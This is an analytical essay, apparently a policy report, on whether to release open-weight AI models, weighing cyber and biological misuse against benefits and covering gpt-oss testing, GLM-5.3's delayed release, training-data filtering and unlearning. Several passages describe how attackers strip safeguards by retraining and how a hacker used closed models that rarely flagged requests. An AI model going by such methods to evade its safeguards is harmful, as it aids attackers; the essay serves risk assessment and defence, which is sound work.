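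With vaccines, little of the delay comes from a lack of knowledge. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. Testing, manufacture and approval took the next eleven months, so a model that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved at most two days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time from sequence to vaccine to 100 days, compared with 326 for the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine. Much of that reduction depends on preparing trials and factories in advance. In August 2025, however, the American government began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design.

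Even 100 days is slow compared with an epidemic. If infections doubled every three days, 100 cases would become about 100,000 in a month. At that rate, detecting an outbreak a week earlier would mean a fifth as many cases when the response begins. Health agencies in many countries already test sewage for known viruses, but these tests can miss a new one. Reading all the genetic material in a sample can reveal something nobody was looking for, and SecureBio has been doing this with American sewage. This method costs far more per sample than testing for known viruses, and such programmes cover only a small part of the population.

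Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that societies should prepare physical protection that works against any airborne disease, even an unidentified one, such as good masks for essential workers and cleaner indoor air. These measures have a threshold that favours the defender in the way Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent a third of infections still leave two, and the epidemic keeps growing. Measures that prevent more than two thirds bring the number below one, and the epidemic dies out. Reaching that threshold would take years, because it requires fitting equipment in many buildings and storing many masks, while a would-be attacker can download a new model on the day it comes out.

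## How much of the harm would happen without the release?

A criminal who can't download a new model will probably use an old one. If the old one is just as good, publishing the new one gives the criminal no extra help, and any damage would have happened anyway. Developers use this substitution argument to justify publishing models they know people could misuse.

The argument applies to benefits too, so a redundant release does little good as well as little harm. A developer that expects large benefits and almost no added harm needs to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that the new model is better than existing models at medicine but not at hacking.

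To be a realistic option for an attacker, the substitute must also be about as good as the released model at the harmful task, as easy to use without anyone watching, and no more expensive to run.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most careful use of the substitution argument comes from OpenAI, which had to decide in 2025 whether to release the open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers had usually reported how often such models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what a model can do after retraining. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore made private versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible at biology and cyber tasks, to estimate the worst an attacker could make it do (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build an equally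 good model from scratch.

They compared these altered versions of gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered versions were no more capable than o3, they were presumably below the threshold too. They also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to find out how much the release would add to what anyone could already download.

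In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most of OpenAI's tests, another open-weight model had already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The altered model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

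In cybersecurity, the alterations made little difference. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and giving up too early, which have little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed.

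OpenAI published the study on 5 August 2025, and its researchers concluded that the release added only a small risk. They probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because they had not altered those models in the same way. But they used small training sets and simple tools, so a well-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. The results are test scores, and nobody knows how much three to five extra points on a biology test would change anyone's chance of making a weapon.

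### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI's conclusion still holds for gpt-oss, which adds even less now that anyone can download better models. But it doesn't extend to the best open-weight models of late 2026. The models in the 2025 study failed their simulated network attacks, while AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 has completed three of Irregular's. The two sets of tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it's no longer safe to assume that open-weight models can't carry out a long attack.

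In biology, the comparison with o3 was reassuring only because OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold. By then, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Anthropic has since judged that its latest closed model could give such help. If an altered open-weight model matched that one, that would be a reason not to release it.

In August 2026, a year after the gpt-oss release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Brockman's post linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3. OpenAI sells closed models and would benefit if people believed the warning. But it is consistent with OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss, because GLM-5.3 had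 no equal among open-weight models at building exploits. Z.ai's model card, the description that the company published with the weights, gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws triggered | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: share of points | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: exploits built, out of 869 | 29 | 36 | 105 |

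The substitution argument works well on CyberGym, where the model triggers a flaw that somebody has already found, because Kimi K3 was nearly as good as GLM-5.3. It fails on ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 built almost three times as many exploits as Kimi K3, or nearly twice as many (130 to 70) when both had more time. These are Z.ai's own figures, but the ExploitBench results from CAISI and the Japanese institute are close to them. A developer that reported only CyberGym could truthfully say that its model was barely ahead of the alternatives while releasing a new and dangerous capability.

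### Small steps that add up

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored about eight points more than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 scored about 22 more than Kimi K3. A rule that allowed any release scoring up to 25 points above the best open-weight model would have allowed both. Together, the two releases raised the best open-weight score by about 30 points in about ten weeks, an increase the rule would have blocked in a single release.

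The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Wallace and colleagues foresaw it and advised developers to also consider the absolute risk, because a series of releases could bring open-weight models to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change". Average scores can also hide an important change. GLM-5.3 showed the ability to run any code on seven ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3 showed it on none. That ability probably matters more to an attacker than the 22 points suggest.

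The usual comparison also leaves out how a release affects later ones. People can build on a published model. For example, Hugging Face users have posted 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3, which need less memory and so run on cheaper machines. If publishing a model increases the chance of a more dangerous release or brings it forward, part of the later harm should be counted as harm from the earlier release. That part is hard to estimate, but leaving it out means treating it as zero.

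A developer can compare its new model with both the best open-weight model now available and the best one from a year earlier. The first comparison is the right one for estimating what this release adds. The second would show how quickly the combined effect of successive releases is growing, which matters to anyone deciding whether the releases should continue.

### Can attackers use closed models instead?

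Attackers who lack a good open-weight model may be able to use a closed one. Uren describes an investigation by OALABS Research into a single hacker who used the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests as violations of their rules. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with a version of Qwen running on a private machine. Withholding one more open-weight model would have done little to protect those companies.

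Other attackers steal accounts or buy access from the illegal resellers that the NCSC describes. But a closed model is usually a worse substitute than an open one, because the company can shut down the account mid-attack or improve its safeguards. The hacker in Uren's example used an older Claude model, and might do worse with the protected models that Fasano and colleagues tested.

The calculation therefore needs an estimate of how many attacks would have happened by other means. In a hypothetical example, attackers use a new open-weight model in 1,000 successful intrusions in a year. If they would have managed 600 of these with older open-weight models and 150 with closed ones, the release is responsible for the other 250. Counting all 1,000 would overstate the harm fourfold, and counting none because attackers have alternatives would leave out those 250.

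How much of the harm would happen anyway depends on the type of attack. Uren writes that "workaday hacking" no longer requires the best models, so most of it would continue without any particular release. Attackers who want to build new exploits have fewer alternatives. In biology, the open-weight models that Reflection AI compared scored similarly on dangerous pathogens, so another model at that level would add little knowledge. An open model as capable as the best closed ones would add more, because developers of the closed models filter dangerous biology requests and an attacker may find no unfiltered equivalent.

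### If the substitute arrives later

A substitute that doesn't exist yet can still limit the effect of a release. Suppose a release does $5 billion of good and $4 billion of harm each month until another developer publishes an equal model. The release is worth $6 billion if that takes six months and $3 billion if it takes three. If the monthly harm were $6 billion, the release would cause a net loss of $6 billion over six months or $3 billion over three. Getting the substitute sooner halves the net gain or loss, but doesn't make a harmful release beneficial.

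This changes if people use the waiting time to strengthen their defences. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefit each month it is public. Attacks with it cost $12 billion in the first month if defenders haven't repaired the flaws it can find, and $4 billion a month after they have. A rival will publish an equal model at the start of the seventh month, whatever this developer does. The outcome is the same in every case from the eighth month onwards, so the table covers only the first seven. All the figures are invented.

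| What happens | Benefit | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes at once | $35 billion | $36 billion | −$1 billion |
| It never publishes, and defenders do nothing until the rival does | $5 billion | $12 billion | −$7 billion |
| It never publishes, and defenders repair the flaws before the rival does | $5 billion | $4 billion | +$1 billion |
| It publishes after a month in which defenders do nothing | $30 billion | $32 billion | −$2 billion |
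| It publishes after a month in which defenders repair the flaws | $30 billion | $24 billion | +$6 billion |

Publishing at once is $6 billion better than never publishing if defenders would waste the six months, because the first wave of attacks will come anyway and the public gets the benefits sooner. It is $2 billion worse if defenders would use the six months to repair the flaws. The best result comes from a short delay that defenders use well. If they don't use it, a short delay is slightly worse than none, because the same wave of attacks comes a month later and the public loses a month of benefits.

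Defenders can use the time before a substitute arrives only if someone gives them the model or tells them what it has found, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and if they can finish something useful in that time. The best open-weight models are about half a year behind in cyber ability, which is long enough to repair a great deal of software. In biology, a company could update its DNA screening in that time, but nobody could improve the air in most public buildings. A delay would still shorten the period of danger. If a release adds $10 billion a year to the expected loss from epidemics, each six months of delay avoids about $5 billion of that loss but also gives up six months of the release's benefits.

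### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to the model card, the model's cyber ability had developed "faster than we expected". Baptista and Chen (2026) of Reuters report that the company planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. A few launch partners would have access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which is not entirely independent because it has worked with Z.ai on risk management, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights. The delay gives other Chinese developers a precedent to follow.

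To help defenders, Z.ai also planned to audit selected open-source projects under an initiative called Open Source Shield, and it launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). So programmers could benefit from the model before anyone could download it.

*GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, dates the release to 28 August, as planned. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), from the Italian company noze, dates it to 25 August, so the delay lasted between 11 and 14 days. Before the full release, Z.ai had published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,000 times and the full model 94,000 times. The model card gives no cyber results for Flash.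 If Flash has much of the full model's ability, the delay protected people less than it seemed to.

Two weeks was a short time for testing. CAISI needed 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to assess it, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber ability on 17 September, about three weeks after anyone could download the model. Z.ai's partners could still have run narrower tests. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards with simple techniques, so two weeks should have been enough to discover how weak those safeguards were. The model card contains no results from Z.ai's security assessments.

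Stronger safeguards would have done little to stop a determined attacker. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before they sell access to the model. This could make some large hosting services safer, but it has no effect on a criminal who runs a private copy.

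The delay could have helped most by giving developers time to fix flaws. Z.ai keeps a public register of flaws that its partners and other teams have found using GLM models. On 18 August it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity, according to noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026). The finders had disclosed 53 and were keeping the other 2,383 secret, as is usual while developers prepare a fix. The developers would have had to fix nearly 240 of those a day to finish by 28 August.

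Checking the findings also takes time. In an earlier experiment described by noze, AI models searching for flaws caused 759 crashes in 60 projects, but people checking them by hand confirmed only nine new flaws. The entries in Z.ai's register may be more reliable than raw crashes, but someone still has to confirm each one, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until somebody else finds it, and Z.ai was about to publish a model that could help attackers find such flaws.

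Two weeks was probably enough for well-staffed projects to repair their most serious flaws. Firefox and Chrome, for example, could each have sent out two weekly updates. Volunteer projects and organisations that install updates slowly would have needed longer. By comparison, the defenders who received Mythos Preview had nearly five months before GLM-5.3 became public.

Users lost very little from the two-week delay. If a comparable open-weight model was six months away, the delay took up about 8% of the time in which GLM-5.3 could make a difference, and noze reports that people could already use the model through Z.ai's paid service. Z.ai could probably have waited longer, since the next open-weight model likely to match GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, Kimi K3.1 Pro, wasn't due until early November. Z.ai couldn't have been sure of that in August, but it could have tied the release to how many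 of the critical flaws in its own register had been repaired, and set a latest release date in case a rival published first.

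## Can dangerous abilities be removed before release?

Besides delaying release, developers can try to change a model before they publish it, so that it stays useful to programmers and clinics but gives attackers little help. If this worked, they could publish more capable models and still expect more benefit than harm.

Suppose a release would bring $30 billion in benefits, $25 billion in expected harm from biological misuse and $10 billion from cyber misuse, a net loss of $5 billion. These figures are invented. The developer then removes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. This reduces the benefits by 5%, because some biologists find the model less useful, but prevents 80% of the biological harm, so the release now has a net benefit of $13.5 billion. If attackers can easily restore the knowledge, so that removing it prevents only 10% of the biological harm, the release has a net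 loss of $4 billion. The model might look equally safe on the day of release in both cases, so a developer needs to know how easily other people can restore the knowledge.

### Refusing and not knowing

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests. After the model has learned from an enormous amount of text, they give it examples of such requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights until it turns down similar ones. The model still contains what it learned from the text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who compared this kind of late training to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

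People with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of published text models retrained to disable them. Testers have found the refusals of recent open-weight models weak even without such retraining. The Decoder reports this of Kimi K3 in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

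A developer can also publish a separate program that screens requests and answers. Anyone running the model can switch this program off, but Tse and colleagues recommend it because it prevents accidents, deters misuse by unskilled people and gives companies that build on the model a starting point.

Developers can instead keep dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. An attacker who removes such a model's refusals should gain little dangerous knowledge.

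### How data filtering works

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in how much text about dangerous biology the team had removed from the data before training.

The training data contained hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the filter had two automatic stages. First, an AI model listed the technical terms in 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and a simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training text.

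In the second stage, a small AI model classified the remaining documents by whether they were about the unwanted subject. A news story about a hospital infection, for example, might contain two listed terms and still be harmless. The team trained the small model on about 198,000 labelled examples. Running it took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the first and longest part of training, they skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. In the shorter final part, they tried the word search alone, which removed 9.36% of the documents, and both stages together, which removed 4.96%.

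O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with an existing set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format where the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

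The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the general-knowledge tests left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap so much with the material the filter removed. Scientists in those fields are the legitimate users most likely to notice a loss, so filtering probably reduced useful ability more than the tests show.

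### How long the effect lasts

To imitate an attacker, the team trained the filtered models further on text about the missing subject. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of training, each a small adjustment to the weights, on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. The team also trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. The filtered models' knowledge of the sensitive subject stayed the same, while one of the best safeguards added after training quickly stopped working.

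Ten thousand steps is a lot more than earlier safeguards withstood, but it isn't much for an attacker. The attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and Casper and colleagues note that the computing might cost tens of dollars.

Good training text may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues report that the collection of sensitive biology documents and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the collection was only a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. Someone assembling the dangerous material would need to recognise it, and a person with that expertise needs the model less. So filtering probably works best against the novices who would otherwise gain most. This protection would weaken if a skilled group retrained a filtered model and published the copy. Nobody knows how much effort that would take, because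 nobody has measured how the quality of the material affects the outcome.

### Supplying the missing text

A filtered model can still use information it is given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. An attacker could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by giving the model documents or a web search tool.

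O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model, so the model adds less in this case. The study of novices working at a computer gives some support for this, since people who already had the key paper did no better with models than without. But a reader can't ask a paper questions, and a model that knows the subject may help a beginner choose what to look for and notice what is missing. Human experts search the literature in their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, but they know of no test of this in large models. If they are right, a model that has a search tool but lacks knowledge of the subject would be less useful than a knowledgeable one.

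The team added a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful subject. Models with both safeguards mostly failed to use the supplied text, so the two complement each other. Neither safeguard held, alone or combined, when the attacker could both retrain the model and supply documents.

The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology by mixing invented documents into the training text, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. The fake documents gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often increased the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the field's vocabulary from them to guess better.

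### Would it work in a leading model?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in this experiment. Larger models often learn more from each document, so the few dangerous documents a filter misses could matter more. They may also work out a missing fact from harmless information. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as unsolved problems. They also report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the method. Several developers say they filter their training text, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

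Filtering mistakes are also expensive. A developer may discover only at the end of training that a filter has failed, and would then have to either pay to retrain the model or release it anyway.

Even a perfect filter prevents little harm while attackers can use public models that already have dangerous knowledge, such as those in Reflection AI's comparison. Filtering is most useful for a model that would otherwise exceed the dangerous abilities of existing open-weight models, but there is also the least evidence about filtering such models.

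### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided the first well-documented case in a leading model when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. During training, the company had noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

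Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts at every task in a private test, in which the model had to take control of software such as the Linux kernel by using a recently disclosed flaw. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
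| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored about 57 points higher than Kimi K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, a sixth of the gain, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. An attacker would fail about one time in five instead of one in ten, which would hardly hinder someone who can keep trying in private.

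AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The release met this standard, since Moonshot says that closed models available for at least three months were still ahead. But the comparison with closed models favours Moonshot, because attackers can't use those models in private. DeepSeek's score is stronger support for the release. If a downloadable model could already solve 85.7% of these tasks, K3.1 Pro added little to this particular skill. Even without the cuts, it would have been only five points ahead.

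AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a hacking test on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. The released version of K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that a successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

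So the model that Moonshot had deliberately weakened was still among the most capable models for cyberattacks that anyone could download. This isn't very surprising, because taking over a network requires a model to keep to a plan, use other programs and recover from mistakes, and it can learn these skills from ordinary programming work. AISI's results don't include the version without the cuts, so they can't show whether the cuts reduced this ability at all.

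### Why biology may be easier to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, for example, their models could still produce it and were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Filtering out an obscure laboratory result works better because a model can't easily infer it from other text, whereas it can learn to be rude from almost any text.

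Much of what an attacker would need to know about pathogens is of the first kind. Hacking depends more on general skill. Finding a flaw in a program means understanding what the program does and noticing where it could go wrong, which is also how programmers fix ordinary bugs. Removing everything relevant to hacking would make a model bad at programming, one of the main uses of these models. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit attack skills at all without also limiting defence.

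Filtering also affects defenders differently in the two fields. In software, a filter that weakens attackers and defenders equally may prevent little net harm. In biology, a filter would deprive some researchers of a useful assistant, but most defences against disease would work as before.

The two results aren't directly comparable, though. O'Brien and colleagues filtered small models' training data from the beginning and tested the models on questions, while Moonshot tested a very large model on practical tasks. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot therefore made its cuts after K3 had already learned whatever its original training text contained about hacking. Filtering that text too might have had a larger effect, but Moonshot would have had to train a new model from scratch to find out.

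Dangerous and useful knowledge also overlap in biology. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing an entire field of science gives lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic does not. For lasting protection, a developer therefore has to remove the most dangerous facts along with much of the surrounding virology, which vaccine researchers need.

### Unlearning and tamper resistance

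Filtering training data does not help with a model that has already been trained. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove knowledge after training (unlearning) and to make safeguards hard to undo (tamper-resistant training). In one kind of tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's changes to the model and adjusts it until the safeguard still works after such changes.

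Methods for removing dangerous abilities before release have a poor record. Their inventors often report that a safeguard survived thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best have lasted only a few hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many failed within dozens. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and make its writing less fluent. Each method also usually prepares the model for only a few of the many kinds of change an attacker could make.

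Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than erase it. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which the knowledge returned after a very small amount of training on unrelated material, which could not have restored it if it were really gone. Even a model that had forgotten a subject could still use documents about it, as a model trained on filtered data can.

These methods may improve. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say they think it is far too early to dismiss them and want developers to invest more in them. Casper and colleagues suggest applying them for longer, or from the start of training, but acknowledge that there may be a fundamental limit to how much anyone can remove afterwards. For now, a developer deciding whether to publish should assume that these methods add little protection against a competent attacker.

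A newer approach combines some advantages of filtering and unlearning. During the original training, the developer steers selected abilities into separate parts of the model, and leaves those parts out of the published version. Vetted scientists could use the complete model through a controlled service, while everyone else could download the published version. Legitimate virologists would lose much less than they do with filtering. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated the approach only in small models.

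### What developers are advised to do

In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues advise developers of open-weight models to put most of their effort into measures that take effect before release. They rank data filtering among the most durable of these, but recommend combining it with others, including staged release, because no measure is reliable alone.

They also advise developers to test the version of a model that an attacker could make from its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so testing only the intact model becomes more misleading as models improve. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such tests.

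Because no one knows how long a safeguard will last, Tse and colleagues say risk estimates for open-weight models should have wider uncertainty ranges than those for closed ones. In the example at the start of this section, the release was worth $13.5 billion if the change prevented 80% of the biological harm, lost $4 billion if it prevented 10%, and broke even at about 26%. A developer that isn't fairly confident its safeguard will prevent more than the break-even share of harm shouldn't count on it to justify the release.

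After release, developers have to rely largely on others, such as hosting sites, which can check who downloads the riskiest models and watch for altered copies. Developers can also mark the weights so that investigators can recognise a model even after someone has changed it. A determined person can defeat these marks, but the marks make anonymous misuse harder and could help a court establish where a model came from.

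Maier suggests asking other developers for the kind of comparison Moonshot published, between a model trained with the dangerous material filtered out and one trained with it left in. This is fairly cheap for a developer that filters only the later stages of training, since both versions can start from the same base. A developer that filters from the beginning would have to train a leading model twice. It could instead train a pair of small models, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and publish how much the filter removed and how long the effect lasted, though the result might not hold for the large model.

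## What does open release give the public that paid access does not?

A programmer who uses Kimi K3 to fix a bug gets the same fix whether Moonshot publishes the weights or only sells access to the model. The same is true of most everyday uses of open-weight models, so most of their value isn't a benefit of publishing the weights. The benefits of publishing are the things people would lose if the developer offered the same model only as a paid service. They would lose some price competition, the ability to run the model privately, some freedom to adapt it, protection against its withdrawal, and some kinds of research. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests that network defenders would lose something too.

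### Lower prices

Any company with enough computers can sell access to an openly released model. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that OpenRouter users paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models that summer and $1.86 for closed ones.

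Nagle and Yue also estimate that users could save $24.8 billion a year by choosing open models more often. For each closed model, they looked for an open one that cost less and scored higher on a standard test, then calculated what users would have saved by switching. The savings came to about 70% of all spending on the platform, and they applied that rate to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion. A lower savings rate reduces the estimate to $20.1 billion, while other estimates of the market's size give savings of between $24.5 billion and $48.3 billion.

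But users did not save this $24.8 billion, because they kept paying for closed models. Some may not have known about the alternatives. Others had good reasons to stay, such as the cost of rebuilding their software around a new model, which the estimate leaves out (Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). The figure is therefore a poor measure of what open release was giving the public.

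Nagle and Yue's reverse calculation is more useful here. They estimated that if users of open models had been forced to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, it would have cost them an extra 1.0% to 3.5% of total spending, or $350 million to $1.23 billion in 2025. The figure is small because fewer people used open models and some closed models were also cheap.

Lindy, a start-up with 25 staff, says its costs of running models fell by about 95% when it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending by nearly half, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). But these savings come from using a cheaper model, which a developer can sell without publishing it. Z.ai itself charges only $0.15 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3 Flash. It might charge more if nobody else could host the model, but no one knows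 how much more.

The largest open-weight models also save users less than average. In July 2026, the investor Tunguz found that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. So a developer could withhold its most capable model, publish a smaller one, and still give users much of the saving.

Open models may also hold down the price of closed ones, as Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues. The price American businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). Competition from open models probably contributed, but businesses were also switching from the most expensive models to cheaper ones, including some closed ones.

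### Privacy, adaptation and permanence

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. This may be why open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries, although *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that they were still far from the norm in business.

Private hosting is expensive for large models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculate in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes at least $200,000 worth of chips, before the cost of servers, electricity and staff. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many weights. A clinic therefore gains privacy mainly from small models, which can run on a personal computer, while the largest models offer privacy to organisations that can afford the hardware. People who use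 an open-weight model through a platform such as OpenRouter still send their data to another company.

A closed developer could offer some of the same protection by contract, for example by promising to delete customers' data immediately. This would satisfy many businesses, but not those that can't legally send records outside, or a ministry that doesn't trust a foreign supplier.

Paid access can also partly replace open weights for adapting models. The legal technology company Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and says it beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document review that it used to do with Claude. But Harvey had earlier built its product by customising closed models, according to Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). With open weights, Harvey can retrain the model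 as much as it likes and doesn't depend on a supplier that might launch a competing product. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that only 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on outside partners to do it.

Permanence is harder for paid access to provide. Solaiman and colleagues note that the model behind a paid service can change without notice, which may break a product or make a scientific result impossible to repeat. A closed developer could promise to keep a version available for five years, but it can't guarantee that its government will allow it, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

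A published model protects against such losses. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing access to its model for a month, which would cost it $1 million. Avoiding that risk is worth $50,000 a year, far less than the price of the chips needed to run a large model. The company can instead rent the model from one hosting company and move to another if the first withdraws it, so the protection is cheap for anyone who doesn't also need privacy.

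### Concentration of power

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of business spending on AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to *2026* (2026), a survey-based report by Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. More than 200 organisations signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. The signatories include cloud and chip companies that earn money when people run open models, but also OpenAI and Google, which sell closed ones. The letter concedes that modified copies of released weights are hard to trace.

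Spending has become more concentrated despite open release, though it might have become even more so without open models. In the same year, open models' share of business usage rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending was only 4%. Spending figures therefore understate how many people have an alternative to the three leading companies.

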